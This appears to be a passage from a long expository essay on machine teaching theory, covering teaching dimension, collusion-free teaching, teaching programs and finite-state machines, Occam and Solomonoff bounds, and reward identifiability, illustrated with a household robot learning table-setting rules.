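An imitator that needs only to act acceptably has to stay within what *f* permits, which is easier than finding *f*. The robot could use the good china only when every rule in its version space permits it, and ordinary plates otherwise. If *H* contains the intended rule, this robot never uses the good china when that rule forbids it. When the candidates are "even" and "any number", it uses the good china for every even party after the first demonstration, without knowing which rule is right. If the person meant "any number", the robot only misses the chance to use the good china at odd parties.

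This caution requires an action that is always acceptable, and it can be very restrictive. If there is one unlucky number, the robot can never use the good china for a party size it hasn't seen, because that size might be the unlucky one. A less cautious learner could always propose a party one larger than the largest it has seen. Once it has seen a party larger than the unlucky number, all its proposals are valid, but it has no way to detect when that has happened.

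A robot also can't usually choose its situations, because it has to lay the table for whoever is coming. The learner in the basic model may produce any valid example. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to a version closer to the robot's task, in which the adversary supplies the beginning of a string and the learner must complete it.

Even then, the guarantee covers only what happens eventually. For a finite class, Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a fixed number of distinct examples after which the learner can produce valid new ones forever. For infinite classes, *Language Generation* (2025) points out that the time to success can depend arbitrarily on the intended set and on the order of the examples. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) adds that a class may allow eventual success without any control over errors within a fixed number of steps. That is a serious limitation for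 a robot whose early mistakes are harmful. In the case of the unlucky number, one labeled mistake would remove this limitation, because telling the robot not to use the good china for thirteen guests also settles the rule for every other party.

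## The smallest set of examples that leaves one candidate

One labeled mistake is sure to settle the rule about the good china only if the robot knows that the family has exactly one unlucky number. If the family might have none, the person can still show with one example that thirteen is unlucky. But if no number is unlucky, she has no mistake to show. The robot would then have to see good china used at every party size from one to twenty guests, because any size she left out could still be the unlucky one.

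Only one rule in *H* fits a teaching set, and the teaching dimension of *H* is the size of the smallest such set for whichever rule needs the most examples:

TD(*H*) = max over *f* in *H* of min { |*D*| : *D* is a teaching set for *f* }.

*The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) credits the definition of teaching dimension to Shinohara and Miyano (1991) and Goldman and Kearns (1995). An example here is a situation with its correct answer, which may be "no". The rules about unlucky numbers have a teaching dimension of twenty because the rule that no number is unlucky needs twenty examples, although the other twenty rules need only one each. Theorists usually describe this case as teaching the empty set in a class that also contains every one-element set.

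A rule with a cutoff is much easier to teach. If good china is acceptable for up to *n* guests, a teacher who knows *n* needs only two examples, a "yes" for *n* and a "no" for *n* + 1. If the examples were drawn at random from 1,000 party sizes, it would take 1,500 draws on average to hit both. Random examples get close much sooner. With a cutoff near the middle, 200 draws leave only about nine sizes undecided. Getting close is easy for the unlucky numbers too, since a robot that assumes there is no unlucky number is wrong about at most one size. Teaching dimension instead measures how many well-chosen examples it takes to eliminate every error.

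Some rules have no finite teaching set. If parties can be of any size, "no unlucky number" is one of them. *The Teaching Complexity of Erasing Pattern Languages With Bounded Variable Frequency* (Gao, 2019) gives an example with a very simple rule. A pattern is a string of letters and variables, and it generates every string you can get by replacing each variable with a string, possibly empty, that stays the same wherever the variable appears. The pattern 0 generates only the string 0. A teacher can label 0 as correct and any finite number of other strings as incorrect. Let *m* be the length of the longest labeled string. The pattern "0, then *m* copies of *x*" also fits all the labels, because it generates 0 and otherwise only strings longer than *m*. If *H* allows each variable to appear at most *k* times, the teacher needs only a finite set, with 0 labeled correct and the strings of two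 to *k* + 1 zeros labeled incorrect.

### Two boards out of 15,624

*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which two demonstrations can replace thousands. Each of the board's six slots is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond, which differ in number of edges. At least one slot must be full, so there are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 possible boards. The intended rule is to pick the diamond with the most edges and, if several tie, the rightmost one.

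The learner gives each slot a score,

*w*₁ × position + *w*₂ × number of edges,

and picks the slot with the highest score. Positions run from 1 to 6, and an empty slot has no edges. The learner starts without knowing the weights, and the demonstrations have to supply them. These two boards are enough:

| Board | Slot 1 | Slots 2 to 5 | Slot 6 | Correct pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | square | triangles | triangle | slot 1 |
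| All squares | square | squares | square | slot 6 |

On the mixed board, the square in slot 1 must outscore the triangle in slot 6, so *w*₁ + 4*w*₂ > 6*w*₁ + 3*w*₂, which simplifies to *w*₂ > 5*w*₁. On the board of squares, the square in slot 6 must outscore the one in slot 5, so 6*w*₁ + 4*w*₂ > 5*w*₁ + 4*w*₂, which simplifies to *w*₁ > 0. Both weights are therefore positive, and the weight on edges is more than five times the weight on position.

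That is enough for every other board. If the correct diamond has more edges than another, it gains at least *w*₂ from its edges and loses at most 5*w*₁ from its position, since no two slots are more than five places apart. If they have the same number of edges, the correct one is further to the right, so it scores higher as long as *w*₁ is positive. Bharti and colleagues give the weights 1 and 10 as an example. A learner with weights 1 and 4 would choose correctly when edge counts are tied but fail on the mixed board, where the square in slot 1 scores 17 and the triangle in slot 6 scores 18.

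A single board can't determine the behavior. Only a board whose correct pick is slot 1 can establish that *w*₂ > 5*w*₁, and only a tie, where the correct pick is never slot 1, can establish on its own that *w*₁ > 0. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit the two boards, but they all lead to the same pick on every board, so the two boards determine the behavior without determining the weights.

### Finding the smallest set

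Each comparison between the correct slot and another gives a difference vector, which records how far apart the two slots are in position and in edges. The comparison on the mixed board gives (−5, 1), and the one on the board of squares gives (1, 0). Any other comparison, on any board, gives some vector (*p*, *q*), and

(*p*, *q*) = *q* × (−5, 1) + (*p* + 5*q*) × (1, 0).

Neither multiplier is negative, so the inequality for (*p*, *q*) follows from the two we already have. If we draw all the difference vectors as arrows from one point, they fill a wedge, or a cone if there are more features. The vectors (−5, 1) and (1, 0) lie along its edges, which are called extreme rays. Bharti and colleagues prove that a set of demonstrations teaches the rule exactly when it supplies at least one vector on every extreme ray.

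Their algorithm, TIE (Teach using Iterative Elimination), has two steps:

1. Go through the difference vectors from all the states. For each one, solve a linear program to find out whether some weights satisfy all the other inequalities but violate this one. If none do, discard the vector. One vector remains for each extreme ray.
2. Find the smallest set of states that supplies a vector on every remaining ray.

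A computer can do the first step efficiently. The second step is a set cover problem, where the goal is to cover a collection of items with as few of the available groups as possible. Set cover is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every instance quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Bharti and colleagues show that finding the smallest teaching set is at least as hard as set cover by turning any set cover problem into a teaching problem. They give each item a vector at height 10 above a circle and space the vectors evenly around it. None of these vectors is a combination of the others, so every item has its own extreme ray. Each group becomes a state whose demonstration supplies the vectors of the items in that group. The smallest teaching set then corresponds to the smallest cover, so a fast way to find the smallest teaching set would also solve set cover. The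 construction needs only three features. With two, as in the diamond game, the wedge has at most two edges and the problem is easy.

A teacher who settles for a nearly smallest set can build one by repeatedly adding the state that covers the most uncovered rays. The set's size is at most the minimum times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions. Bharti and colleagues tested this greedy method on a family of problems with three features, and it found a smallest set at all twelve sizes they tried. Teaching rewards involves a similar covering problem.

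### A feature the teacher did not expect

Bharti and colleagues assume that the teacher knows everything about the learner, including which features it uses. Suppose the learner also has a feature for color, worth 1 for a red diamond and 0 for a white one, with its own weight *w*₃. The teacher doesn't know this, and every diamond on her two boards is red. Color then adds the same amount to every slot's score and cancels out of every comparison, so the boards don't constrain *w*₃.

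A learner with weights 1, 10 and 100 picks correctly on both boards. But it takes a red triangle over a white square, because no advantage in edges or position makes up for the 100 points for red. The intended rule is still in the version space, with *w*₃ = 0, but so is "take a red diamond if there is one".

A teacher who knew about the feature could fix this by showing each board in two versions, one with the correct diamond red and the rest white, and one with the colors reversed. These four boards establish that the absolute value of *w*₃ is less than both *w*₁ and *w*₂ − 5*w*₁, so *w*₃ is too small to change any pick. Adding one yes-or-no feature unrelated to the task therefore doubles the minimum number of demonstrations from two to four, because the cone now has four extreme rays and no board covers two of them.

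The smallest teaching set is fragile because it has no redundant examples. Fifty boards filled at random with red and white diamonds would be far more than the original learner needs, but they would almost certainly expose a learner that relied mainly on color. This is a reason to be cautious about very small teaching sets for robots with cameras, because nobody has listed the features those robots use.

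### Learners that expect a teacher

So far the learner might adopt any rule that fits the examples. If teacher and learner share a ranking of the rules, fewer examples can be enough. In recursive teaching, the teacher creates this ranking by removing the rules with the smallest teaching sets, then repeating the process with the remaining rules, ignoring those already removed. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples that any rule needs under the best such plan. For the unlucky numbers, it is one instead of twenty. Each rule with an unlucky number needs one example, and once those rules are removed, only "no unlucky number" is left, which needs none. The robot has to follow the same plan and prefer rules removed later, so it assumes that no number is unlucky until an example shows otherwise.

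In preference-based teaching, the learner may rank the possible rules in any way, and the examples have to eliminate only the rules it doesn't rank below the intended one. Gao applies this to patterns that require certain letters to appear in a fixed order, with anything before, between and after them. Without a ranking, teaching "*c*, then *a*, then *t*" takes two examples. "Cat" is correct, which eliminates every pattern that "cat" doesn't fit. "Acta" is incorrect, which eliminates the remaining shorter patterns, such as "*c*, then *a*" and "*a*, then *t*", because "acta" fits them all. If the learner prefers patterns with more letters, "cat" is enough by itself. A preference for simple rules is another possible ranking.

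Examples could, however, serve as a code if the person and the robot agreed on one beforehand. Suppose the family has exactly one unlucky number and the robot sees only acceptable parties, so no finite set of examples can identify the number when used only as evidence. If they had agreed that a party of *n* + 1 guests means that *n* is unlucky, the robot could learn from one party of fourteen that thirteen is unlucky, although the example itself is no more evidence for thirteen than for twelve.

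Goldman and Mathias (1996) proposed a test to exclude such collusion. Once the learner has settled on a rule, it must keep that rule if the teacher adds further examples that fit it. The code fails this test. If the robot sees only a party of fourteen, it guesses thirteen, and it must keep that guess when the teacher adds a party of eight, which fits. If it sees only a party of eight, it guesses seven, and it must keep that guess when the teacher adds a party of fourteen. The robot would therefore have to give two different answers to the same pair of examples.

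The trouble arises because each of the two rules fits the examples meant for the other. No-clash teaching forbids only this. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) note in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* that no-clash teaching needs the fewest examples of any method that passes the Goldman–Mathias test, provided the learner gets all the examples at once.

It can beat the other methods even in the kitchen with two mugs. The four rules there need two demonstrations each, and recursive teaching doesn't reduce this, because no rule is easier than the rest. No-clash teaching needs one:

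| Demonstration | Rule it teaches |
|---|---|
| Red mug on the left, person takes left | Fetch the red mug |
| Red mug on the left, person takes right | Fetch the blue mug |
| Red mug on the right, person takes left | Fetch the mug on the left |
| Red mug on the right, person takes right | Fetch the mug on the right |

The first demonstration also fits "fetch the mug on the left", but a teacher with that rule in mind would have put the red mug on the right. This scheme passes the test against collusion but still looks much like a code, because it works only if the teacher chooses demonstrations according to the table. If a teacher who has never seen the table wants the left mug, and the red mug happens to be on the left, the robot will learn the wrong rule.

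### Teaching compared with random examples

The VC dimension, *d*, is a standard measure of how hard a class is to learn from random examples. It is the largest number of situations for which *H* contains a rule matching each possible combination of "yes" and "no". The class of "up to *n* guests" rules has a VC dimension of one, because no such rule gives "no" for a small party and "yes" for a larger one. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) states that a learner needs on the order of *d*/ε random examples to bring its error rate down to ε.

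Ordinary teaching dimension has little to do with VC dimension. The rules about unlucky numbers have a VC dimension of one however large the parties can be, since no rule forbids two sizes, but their teaching dimension grows with every size added. Recursive teaching dimension, by contrast, is never more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules in a finite class. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes a halving argument for this bound. We pick a situation on which the rules disagree, keep the smaller group, and repeat until one rule remains. Each step at least halves the number of rules, so the situations we picked form a short teaching set for the remaining rule. We then remove that rule from the class and start again.

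Simon and Zilles (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked whether recursive teaching dimension is also at most a constant times *d*. No class known at the time had a recursive teaching dimension of more than one and a half times *d*. The best general bound then became exponential in *d*, until Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017) proved one proportional to *d*² in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) notes that *d* can exceed recursive teaching dimension by any amount, so no similar bound holds in the other direction.

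The linear question appears to be open, since Cai and colleagues were still citing the quadratic bound in November 2026. Their own result, which a team of AI agents found, concerns the related problem of sample compression. In that problem, the task is to keep a few of the given examples from which a fixed procedure can recover the answers to all the rest. They showed that roughly *d*² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The conjecture that a number proportional to *d* is enough also remains open, according to Chernikov (2026) in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*.

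It is also an open question whether no-clash teaching ever needs more than *d* examples. Liu and Li's proof that it doesn't for finite classes must contain an error. The proof removes rules in rounds, much as recursive teaching does, and would also show that recursive teaching dimension never exceeds *d*, which is false for some known classes. Khazaliya and Kuske show that deciding whether just one example per rule is enough for no-clash teaching is NP-complete, even for a restricted family of classes built from planar graphs.

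### When nobody can tell whether a finite set exists

For finitely many rules and situations, a computer can in principle try every set of examples. For infinite classes, there may be no way to tell whether teaching is possible. *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) shows how to turn any computer program into a class of rules that has a finite teaching dimension exactly when the program halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, so none can decide whether an arbitrary class has a finite teaching dimension.

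Caro builds another class of rules from a formal system of mathematics, *F*, by numbering all the pairs of theorems that *F* can prove. Each rule labels every number "yes" or "no", but it can label only finitely many "yes", and only where the two theorems contradict each other. If *F* is consistent, there are no such pairs, so the only rule in the class is "always no" and the teacher needs no examples. If *F* is inconsistent, it can prove anything, so there are infinitely many contradictory pairs. To teach "always no", the teacher would need an example for every one of them.

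The class is therefore teachable exactly when *F* is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes elementary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. So *F* can't prove that this class is teachable, even though teaching it takes no examples.

Checking a proposed teaching set can be just as intractable. Beros and colleagues consider families of sets where a program can list each set's members but may not be able to confirm that something is not a member. Even a machine that could determine whether any given program halts could not always tell whether a finite set of examples singles out one set in such a family.

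## Ruling out simpler rivals one at a time

If a robot ranks "the family has no unlucky number" first among the possible rules, it needs no examples to learn that rule, although no finite set of examples could prove it. A preference for simple rules can also make it possible to teach rules from much larger classes with finitely many examples, including the class of everything a computer can calculate.

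Suppose the person uses the good china when the number of guests is even and greater than four, and treats each choice as the only right one. The robot adopts the simplest rule that fits, and its ranking begins like this:

1. Always use the good china.
2. Never use it.
3. Use it for an even number of guests.
4. Use it for more than four guests.
5. Use it for an even number of guests greater than four.

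Three examples are enough to teach the fifth rule. Using good china for a party of six rules out "never". Using ordinary plates for a party of two rules out "always" and "even", and using them for a party of five rules out "more than four". Infinitely many other rules still fit, such as "even and greater than four, except forty", but the robot ranks them all below the intended rule.

The same method works for any *f* with finitely many rivals ranked at or above it. For each of these rivals, the teacher finds a situation in which it prescribes a different action from *f*, and demonstrates what *f* prescribes there. She needs at most one example per rival, so the set is finite, and *f* is then the highest-ranked rule that fits. The argument has several premises:

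- *H* contains *f*, and the learner really does adopt the highest-ranked rule that fits.
- Only finitely many rules rank at or above *f*. Ranking by length of description guarantees this, because there are only finitely many descriptions of any given length. Ranking by number of conditions doesn't, since "*n* or more guests" is a single condition for every *n*.
- The ranking doesn't change with the examples.
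- The teacher knows the ranking, or at least has a finite list that includes every rule ranked at or above *f*.
- Each of these rivals differs from *f* in some situation that the teacher can demonstrate, which a rule that goes wrong only in a kitchen fire may not.
- Teacher and learner break ties in the same way, or the teacher also rules out every rule tied with *f*.

There are 2ⁿ − 1 binary descriptions shorter than *n* bits, so a rule with a 20-bit description may have about a million simpler rivals, and one with a 100-bit description about 10³⁰. One example often rules out many rivals at once, as the party of two did, but in the worst case each rival takes a separate example to rule out, as each possible unlucky number did.

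### Counting examples when the learner has a preference

Hernández-Orallo and Telle (2018), in *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes*, express the learner's ranking as a weight *w*(*h*) for each rule, with larger weights for simpler rules. The biased teaching dimension of *f* is the smallest number of examples that leaves *f* with a larger weight than any other rule that fits:

BTD(*f*) = min { |*S*| : *f* fits *S*, and *w*(*f*) > *w*(*h*) for every other *h* that fits *S* }.

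They illustrate it with an infinite class in which the six rules with the largest weights differ from one another in only seven situations. Here 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no":

| Rule | Answers in situations 1 to 7 | Weight | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*₁ | 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| *c*₂ | 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| *c*₃ | 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| *c*₄ | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0.05 | 2 |
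| *c*₅ | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| *c*₆ | 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Without the weights, none of the six rules would have a finite teaching set. With them, *c*₄ needs two examples. No single example rules out *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃, because *c*₄ differs from *c*₁ only in situation 3, where *c*₂ and *c*₃ give the same answer as *c*₄. A "no" in situation 3 rules out *c*₁, and a "no" in situation 4 rules out *c*₂ and *c*₃. A lower rank doesn't always make a rule harder to teach. *c*₅ has only a fifth of the weight of *c*₄, but a "no" in situation 5 is enough to teach it, because the other five rules in the table all give "yes" there.

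### Teaching computer programs

Hernández-Orallo and Telle apply this to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Each rule is now a function that some program computes, and the learner prefers functions with shorter programs. Some functions need very many examples, so Hernández-Orallo and Telle look at the average number needed, weighting each function by 2⁻ᵏ, where *k* is the length of its shortest program in bits.

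They write programs in a code that has 2ⁱ codewords of length 2*i* + 1, which means one codeword of one bit, two of three bits, four of five bits and so on. An earlier theorem of Kushilevitz and colleagues shows that the rules in a finite class of *N* need at most 2√*N* examples on average. The calculation adds up, over all lengths, the weight of each program, the number of programs of that length and the average number of examples:

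Σᵢ 2^−(2*i*+1) × 2ⁱ × 2√(2^(*i*+1) − 1).

Hernández-Orallo and Telle conclude that the average is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.4. But their proof uses 2^(*i*−1) in place of the 2ⁱ in the formula above, even though they count 2ⁱ codewords. Using the full count doubles every term, so the bound should be 2(1 + √2), or about 4.8.

Another step needs correcting. The theorem gives an average over all programs up to a certain length, but the proof applies it to the longest ones alone. These make up about half of the programs, so they could need twice as many examples as the average. Allowing for this raises the bound to 4(1 + √2), or about 9.7. The main conclusion, that the average is finite, still holds after both corrections.

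However, a small average doesn't mean that every function can be taught with few examples. The one-bit program has half of the total weight in this code, and programs of up to 19 bits together have about 99.9% of it. A function whose shortest program is hundreds of bits long hardly affects the average, even if teaching it takes a huge number of examples.

No computer could carry out this scheme, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every function. Hernández-Orallo and Telle therefore try ranking programs by a measure based on Leonid Levin's, which adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time on the examples. The learner can then be a computer program. It sets a limit, runs every program whose total could fall within that limit, and raises the limit by one if none fits the examples.

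The teacher's task still can't be automated. An algorithm for it would let us determine whether any two programs compute the same function. We would give each program to the teacher, pass the teacher's examples to the learner, and check whether the learner returns the same program both times. But no algorithm can decide this for all pairs of programs.

Counting running time also makes the ranking depend on the examples, and the argument for a finite set can then fail. Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019), in *The teaching size*, describe a programming language in which nobody can teach such a learner to copy its input. For every string, the language has a fast program that copies everything except that string, while any program that copies every string runs slowly. For any finite set of examples, one of the fast programs fits them all and ranks above every correct program.

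The language is contrived, but the problem led to a better method, which ranks programs by length alone and stops any program that exceeds a fixed time limit. The teacher and learner can then both be computer programs for every function that some program can always compute within the limit. The proof uses one distinguishing example for each shorter program.

### Few examples or short ones

A single example can be millions of symbols long, so the number of examples may be a poor measure of how hard a function is to teach. Telle and colleagues instead count the total length of the examples, which they call the teaching size. There are only finitely many sets of examples of each size, so the teacher can also go through them all in order, starting with the smallest.

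One test of the idea used P3, a language with seven instructions for manipulating strings of 0s and 1s. For each set of examples, the teacher found the shortest program that fit and recorded the set if that program was new. With up to seven symbols in total per set, 17,252 sets taught 5,062 different programs. Of these programs, 663 needed one input-output pair, 2,563 needed two, 1,689 needed three and 147 needed four.

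One program moves the first symbol of a string to the end, turning 10010 into 00101. A single example can't teach it. If the teacher shows only that 0100 becomes 1000, a shorter program that drops the first symbol and always adds a 0 to the end also fits. Adding an example whose input begins with 1 rules out the shorter program. When the teacher could use only one example at a time, many of the programs in the resulting list were long and had the required output built in.

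Telle and colleagues also measured programs and examples in bits, using a more efficient code for the examples. In most cases the examples took fewer bits than the program they taught, which the researchers regard as a reason teaching by example makes sense.

I would expect some of this saving to come from the way P3 programs are written.

Most strings of P3 instructions are useless or duplicate shorter programs, so the language is a wasteful code. Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) later taught 6,548 programs in *When Redundancy Matters*, which required searching through as many as 1.9 billion programs. If those 6,548 programs were numbered, 13 bits would be enough to identify each one. Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo (2021) note in *Conditional Teaching Size* that there is also a limit to how much shorter the examples can be than the program. "Run the learner on these examples"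 is itself a program for the function, so the shortest program can exceed the examples by at most the length of the learner's own code.

Ferri and colleagues studied what happens when many programs or formulas express the same function. Under the scheme in *The teaching size*, which they call Eager, the learner always picks the simplest expression that fits the examples, so it never learns a longer equivalent. Under their alternative, Greedy, the teacher assigns the simplest expression the smallest set of examples that fits it, then repeats with the remaining expressions and sets. The learner follows the same procedure, so a larger set leads it to a different expression.

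With sets of up to five examples, Eager taught 219 of the 256 yes-or-no functions of three variables, and Greedy taught all of them. The advantage shrank when there were many equivalent formulas. In a test with 79,158 formulas for 246 functions, Greedy taught 3,488 formulas, but these covered only 189 functions, while Eager taught 170 functions. Greedy also depends on the teacher following the procedure exactly. An extra correct example can make the learner abandon the right rule, so the method fails Goldman and Mathias's test for collusion.

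### Machines with a limited number of states

Teaching is easier to analyze when the rules are finite-state machines. Each machine moves from state to state as it reads a string, then accepts or rejects the string depending on the state in which it finishes. For example, a two-state machine can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s by switching state at every 1. The strings a machine accepts form its language. The learner prefers languages that need fewer states, and a computer can check whether two machines have the same language.

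Hernández-Orallo and Telle prove that if two machines have at most *k* states each and different languages, they give different answers to some string of at most 2*k* − 2 symbols. The proof sorts the states of both machines into groups:

1. Put the states that answer "yes" in one group and those that answer "no" in another.
2. Split any group in which the same symbol takes different states to different groups.
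3. Repeat the second step until no group splits.

After *r* rounds of splitting, two states are in different groups exactly when some string of at most *r* symbols leads to different answers from them. There are at most 2*k* states, so there are at most 2*k* groups. Each round adds at least one group to the original two, so the splitting ends within 2*k* − 2 rounds. If the two starting states were still in the same group at the end, no string would distinguish the machines, so they would have the same language.

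For *k* = 3, the teacher needs only strings of up to four symbols, of which there are 31 (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16, counting the empty string). Two languages need one state, 24 need two and 1,028 need three, for a total of 1,054. The answers to the 31 strings rule out all but one of these, so the teacher uses far fewer than one example per rival. Languages that need four or more states may also fit, but the learner ranks them lower.

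This list of strings grows quickly, to 524,287 for ten states. A teacher who chooses examples for one particular language can use far fewer. In *Finite and Confident Teaching in Expectation*, Hernández-Orallo and Telle use the table of answers that Dana Angluin's learning algorithm L* collects to put the number at no more than 3*k*³ for *k* states, or 3,000 for ten.

### Complete test suites

Software testers have a similar problem. They have a specification and a device whose inner workings they can't see, and they want a finite set of tests that the device will pass only if it always behaves as specified. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that no such set exists without assumptions about the device. If the longest test has *N* inputs, the device could behave correctly for *N* inputs and go wrong on the next one.

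Testers therefore choose a fault domain, the set of machines that the device might be. A test suite is complete for that domain if every machine in the domain that passes the suite behaves as specified. This is the condition for pinning down a rule, with the fault domain as *H* and the specification as *f*.

The usual fault domain contains every machine with at most *m* states, an idea that Vaandrager and Melse trace to Moore and Hennie. Vasilevskii and Chow independently found the W-method, a practical way to build complete test suites for this domain. The tester brings the device to each state in the specification, tries every short sequence of further inputs, and then applies inputs that distinguish the specified states. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* describes the guarantee for a device with no more states than its specification.

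 In that 2026 paper's account, a device that passes gives the right outputs for all of the infinitely many possible input sequences.

The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of extra states allowed for. For a specification with *n* states and *I* possible inputs, the W-method needs on the order of *n*² × *I*^(*e*+1) tests to allow for *e* extra states, according to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022). With ten states and four inputs, that is about 400 tests for no extra states and about 400 million for ten. Moore's example of a combination lock shows why. Similarly, a kettle with four buttons could work normally until someone presses a secret sequence of ten. To rule out every possible secret sequence, a tester would have to try all 4¹⁰, or just over a million.

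A small bound on the number of states is also hard to justify, since one more yes-or-no variable in the software can double that number. Vaandrager and Melse propose assuming instead that every state of the device is within a few inputs of one the tester knows how to reach. This allows the number of extra states to grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and they prove that some existing methods, including the W-method, already produce complete suites for this larger domain. The assumption seems more realistic for ordinary bugs, but it still excludes the kettle with a long secret code.

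### Random examples and total mistakes

A teacher who doesn't know the learner's ranking well enough to list the rivals can use random examples, if she is willing to accept a small error. Suppose *f* has a description shorter than 100 bits. A learner that picks the shortest rule fitting the examples will then choose from fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. If a candidate is wrong in more than 1% of situations, the chance that it fits *m* random examples is less than 0.99ᵐ. The chance that any such candidate fits all *m* is less than 2¹⁰⁰ × 0.99ᵐ, which falls below 1% after about 7,400 examples.

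This is the Occam bound, which Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published in *Occam's Razor* (1987). The number of examples needed grows linearly with the length of the description, while the number of possible rivals grows exponentially. Doubling the length to 200 bits raises the examples needed only to about 14,300.

But the bound guarantees only, with 99% confidence, that the learner is wrong in at most 1% of situations, provided later situations come from the same distribution as the examples. The learner may still not have found *f*. If fewer than 1% of parties have forty guests, a rule that is wrong only for those parties meets this standard. A teacher who knows about that rival can rule it out with one example.

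Ray Solomonoff's bound limits the total error of a learner that sees the correct answer after each prediction. A simple version applies to a learner that gives each rule a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length of the rule's shortest description in a code that keeps the total weight at or below 1. The learner predicts the answer with more total weight among the rules that still fit. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total can never fall below the weight of the correct rule *f*, so the learner makes at most *K*(*f*) mistakes, however long it continues. Solomonoff's own result also covers processes that involve chance. It limits the expected sum of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities to *K* ln 2 / 2, or about 35 for a process with a 100-bit description.

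Neither version limits when the errors can occur. A robot that will make at most 100 mistakes could lay the table correctly for ten years and then make one the first time it sets places for forty guests. If a teacher could always find a situation in which the learner's prediction was still wrong, she could teach a 100-bit rule with at most 100 corrections, far fewer than one per rival.

### When teacher and learner disagree about simplicity

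The robot can no longer learn "even and greater than four" from the same three parties if it has a short built-in expression for "exactly six guests". That rule also fits all three examples, and if the robot ranks it above the intended rule, it will use ordinary plates for a party of eight. The teacher left out the example that would have ruled out "exactly six" because she thought the robot ranked that rule lower.

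She can protect herself by leaving a margin. Suppose the length of any rule's shortest description differs by at most *c* bits between her language and the robot's. The intended rule may be *c* bits longer for the robot than for her, and a rival may be *c* bits shorter. She therefore has to rule out every rival up to 2*c* bits longer than *f* in her own language. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so if *c* is ten, the twenty-bit margin multiplies the number of potential rivals by about a million. Between two ordinary programming languages, *c* could easily be thousands of bits, and in the worst case she would have no hope of ruling out every rival within the margin.

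Hernández-Orallo and Telle also recommend a margin when the two rankings may differ. They measure it by the learner's confidence, which is the intended rule's share of the total weight of all the rules that fit. In a version of their table with slightly different weights, *c*₅ needs one example to rank first but four to reach 95% confidence, if each example halves the weight of the rules outside the table. For a program of ℓ bits, their upper bound on the extra examples needed for 95% confidence is 19 × 2^ℓ.

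A teacher who is unsure which of several rankings the robot uses can rule out the rivals that rank at or above *f* in any of them. With five possible rankings and at most 100 such rivals in each, 500 examples are enough. If *H* is small enough for her to rule out every rival, the ranking doesn't matter.

*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that responds to evidence more gradually. The learner starts with a score for each rule and multiplies that score by 1 − η whenever an example contradicts the rule. It then picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its score. A single contradiction eliminates a rule when η = 1 and halves its score when η = 0.5.

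If the teacher misjudges the starting scores by a limited factor, the learner's error rate is still bounded. For example, if her estimates are all between half and one and a half times the true scores and she aims for an error rate of ε, the learner's error rate will be at most 3ε. But differences in description length can make her estimates wrong by much larger factors. A ten-bit difference changes a weight of 2⁻ᴷ by a factor of about 1,000, and if this can happen in either direction, the bound rises to about a million times ε.

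Misjudging η can be worse. Devidze and colleagues prove that for any amount of error about η, there are problems in which the learner ends up wrong at least half the time. A teacher who thinks one contradiction eliminates a rule may stop after one, when the learner needs several. In simulations of teaching people to tell moths from butterflies, with 160 images and 67 possible rules, stopping at the wrong time seemed to be the main cause of failure. Devidze and colleagues suggest that the teacher check the learner's progress before stopping.

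## What demonstrations reveal about a reward

A teacher's demonstrations can rule out every rival policy without showing the learner what the teacher wants, as in the example of the hot tea and the red mug. How much the learner can infer about the reward from a policy depends partly on whether the teacher always takes the best action or only tends to.

### Rewards that fit an optimal policy

Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which rewards fit a person who always acts optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their result for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal for a reward *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

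(*P*_π − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

Here *R* lists the reward of each state, *I* is the identity matrix, and *P*_π and *P*ₐ give the chances of moving between states when the person follows π and when she takes action *a*. The product (*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* is the long-run value of each state under π. The condition means that, from every state, π leads on average to states at least as valuable as those that *a* leads to. Each inequality is linear in *R*, so a computer can easily describe the whole set of rewards that fit.

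Suppose a person can move between any two rooms of her house in one step, and she always goes to the kitchen and stays there. The inequalities then require only that the kitchen's reward be at least as high as the living room's and the bedroom's. The rewards (3, 2, 1), (300, 200, 100), (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 1), listed in that order, all fit, and watching her longer in this house would not eliminate any of them.

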